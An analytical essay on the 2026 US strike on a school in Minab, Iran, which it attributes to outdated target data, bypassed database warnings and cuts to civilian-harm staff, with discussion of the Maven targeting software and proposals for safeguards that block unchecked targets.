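After the Kabul strike and Khan's articles on Iraq and Syria, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan in August 2022 to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon then published a formal policy and hired about 166 people to carry it out, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). These staff told commanders whether many civilians lived near a possible target and suggested more precise or smaller weapons, as NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) describes.

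The Pentagon also revised its law of war manual, which had denied that customary law presumed people to be civilians. Since July 2023, the manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. This is the opposite of the counting practice that officials described in 2012. An attacker must now have evidence against a man before firing, though how much is still a matter of judgment.

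The case for the plan was partly military. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As the rate of civilian harm from special operations fell, their success rate rose. This is evidence against the idea that an army must always choose between protecting civilians and completing its missions. It does not prove that protecting civilians made the missions succeed, because better intelligence would improve both.

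Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began dismantling the plan in 2025, before anyone had time to measure what it achieved. ProPublica reports that about 90 percent of the civilian-harm mission is gone and that a center created to support the work exists mostly on paper. The team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one, though the military later refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. A US official told NPR that commands were paying from their own budgets for analysts to do work that the Pentagon had once planned centrally.

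### The school at Minab

At about 11:20 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A second missile followed, less than a minute later according to a surviving teacher. The staff had just learned that war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too.

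These accounts come from Airwars (2026), which has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including a fetus, down from an earlier official figure of 168. The New York Times (2026) cited Iranian officials who put the toll at 175 or more, and Iranian state media reported 182 killed, 168 of them children and 14 adults. Airwars' figure is the most reliable minimum because its researchers checked names and family ties against many sources.

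The school building in Minab had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy, and an American database still listed it as a military target. No one had tracked a person to the school or inferred anything from what people there were doing, so the strike did not result from behavioral targeting. It is relevant because the safeguards that failed there would also have to catch a wrong suspicion score or home address. Some attention to behavior might have saved the school, since a satellite image from December 2025 showed what appeared to be many people playing in the yard.

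The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had labeled the building as military. Satellite images showed that a fence had gone up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school later had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. People familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar explanation.

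An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article by The Decoder based on Los Angeles Times reporting. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. It dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office had warned about its shortcomings in 2020. In July, some two dozen Democratic senators sent Hegseth a letter that repeats the main points of this account and asks for an explanation (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

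Stale target data led to deaths long before the military used modern AI. In 1999 the CIA, relying on old maps, gave the military a target in Belgrade that turned out to be the Chinese embassy. The bombing killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

The target database contained warnings as well as the error. CNN reported on 7 July that both the old database and its partly built replacement indicated that information about Iranian targets had to be updated before use. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an account of that report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets. With little time, the officers first updated entries for the mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft.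 Many lower-priority entries still had old information when the war began, some of it ten years old.

A launcher moves and may fire at somebody, so that order of work was sensible if the officers could strike only what they had checked. The harm came from attacking the unchecked targets anyway. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two sources told CNN senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that the alerts were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, so the people preparing the strikes did not have to search for them.

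The military attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. If each check took ten minutes, one reviewer would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to check them all, and ten reviewers would need 17 hours. These rough figures suggest how much the cuts to Central Command's team could have mattered. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

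It's less certain that a full team would have saved the school. Its members would have needed to check the building itself, and several earlier reviewers had failed to correct the entry. But a team that looks for civilians near each target would have had reason to open a recent image or search for the address. Reuters reported that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

Target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, was another possible check. American doctrine makes it optional. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has publicly established whether Central Command asked for it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws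 of war require.

### What Maven did and did not do

Central Command prepared its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for Project Maven. The system lets staff plan an attack in one program and cuts hours of work to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, Bloomberg's sources said, but it did not do so for Minab.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Palantir is right about Maven's purpose, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had built. That would be a failure of training and design even if the software worked as intended.

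Other officials doubted that new technology was to blame and told The New York Times that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Former military officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) similarly said that the compound would have been on a list people had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might even have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Reviewers would normally have requested that comparison if they had noticed an anomaly, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

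The error was certainly human and predated Maven's use in this war, but Maven may have made it more likely to lead to a strike. Without the software, Central Command might not have prepared 1,000 targets so quickly, and an old naval building might have been held back until someone checked it. Crootof blames the Pentagon's decision process, including its choice to use AI at such speed without the people and procedures to control it. That explanation fits the evidence better than blaming the software or a careless analyst alone.

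Accounts also conflict over the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was connected to Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. No public evidence links Claude to the entry for the school.

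Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old and concern a different task from the one that failed at Minab, where the problem was an out-of-date label on a building whose location was known.

### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. Cohen reports that leaders did not order the third stage, a full review of the intelligence, and that it had not begun by early July. A US official said an independent investigation had replaced it and the two could not run at the same time, but one of Cohen's sources disagreed. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command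 shared what the investigators learned with only a handful of officers, even though commanders still bombing Iran could have used it to avoid another mistake.

The investigating general submitted findings in April. The US official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In May, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He also said the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. If the neighboring base held missiles, it may have been a lawful target, but that would not make the school one. The images show the school as a separate, fenced building, which is hard to reconcile with treating the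 two as a single site.

Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said in July that it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was responsible, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. Until the Pentagon releases it, the account of the bypassed warnings rests on anonymous sources, though several news organizations have confirmed the outdated entry.

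### What makes a limit bind

A limit differs from an alert in what happens if nobody does anything. Under McChrystal's directive, an officer could not bomb a house unless he showed that one of the exceptions applied. At Minab, the entry stayed on the list unless someone stopped to check it, and commanders in a hurry had strong reason not to.

Who can lift the restriction matters just as much. If the commander who wants a strike can also dismiss the warning, the warning protects civilians only as far as he already wants to. Sending the request to someone more senior helps if that person is willing to refuse, which Rumsfeld apparently never was. In Gaza, the lower cap constrained B.'s unit but not the leaders who set it, who were under the same pressure for results.

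After the strike on the school, Palantir added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to the Bloomberg investigation. This does not prove that the earlier version was at fault, since companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause. The new functions may well find errors that people miss. But the commanders in February already had warnings that their intelligence was out of date. Commanders could ignore Maven's warnings just as easily, unless the system also keeps flagged targets off the strike list.

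A binding version would be simple to build. The software could block any fixed target from a strike list until an analyst had examined a recent image of it and signed the entry. If 400 of 1,000 targets had outdated files and each check took 15 minutes, ten analysts could finish in ten hours. Commanders would still need an exception for urgent threats, such as a launcher about to fire, and someone outside the unit would have to review how often they used it. An old naval compound would rarely qualify. Its buildings could not move, so the military could have left them until the second day of the war while an analyst checked a recent image.
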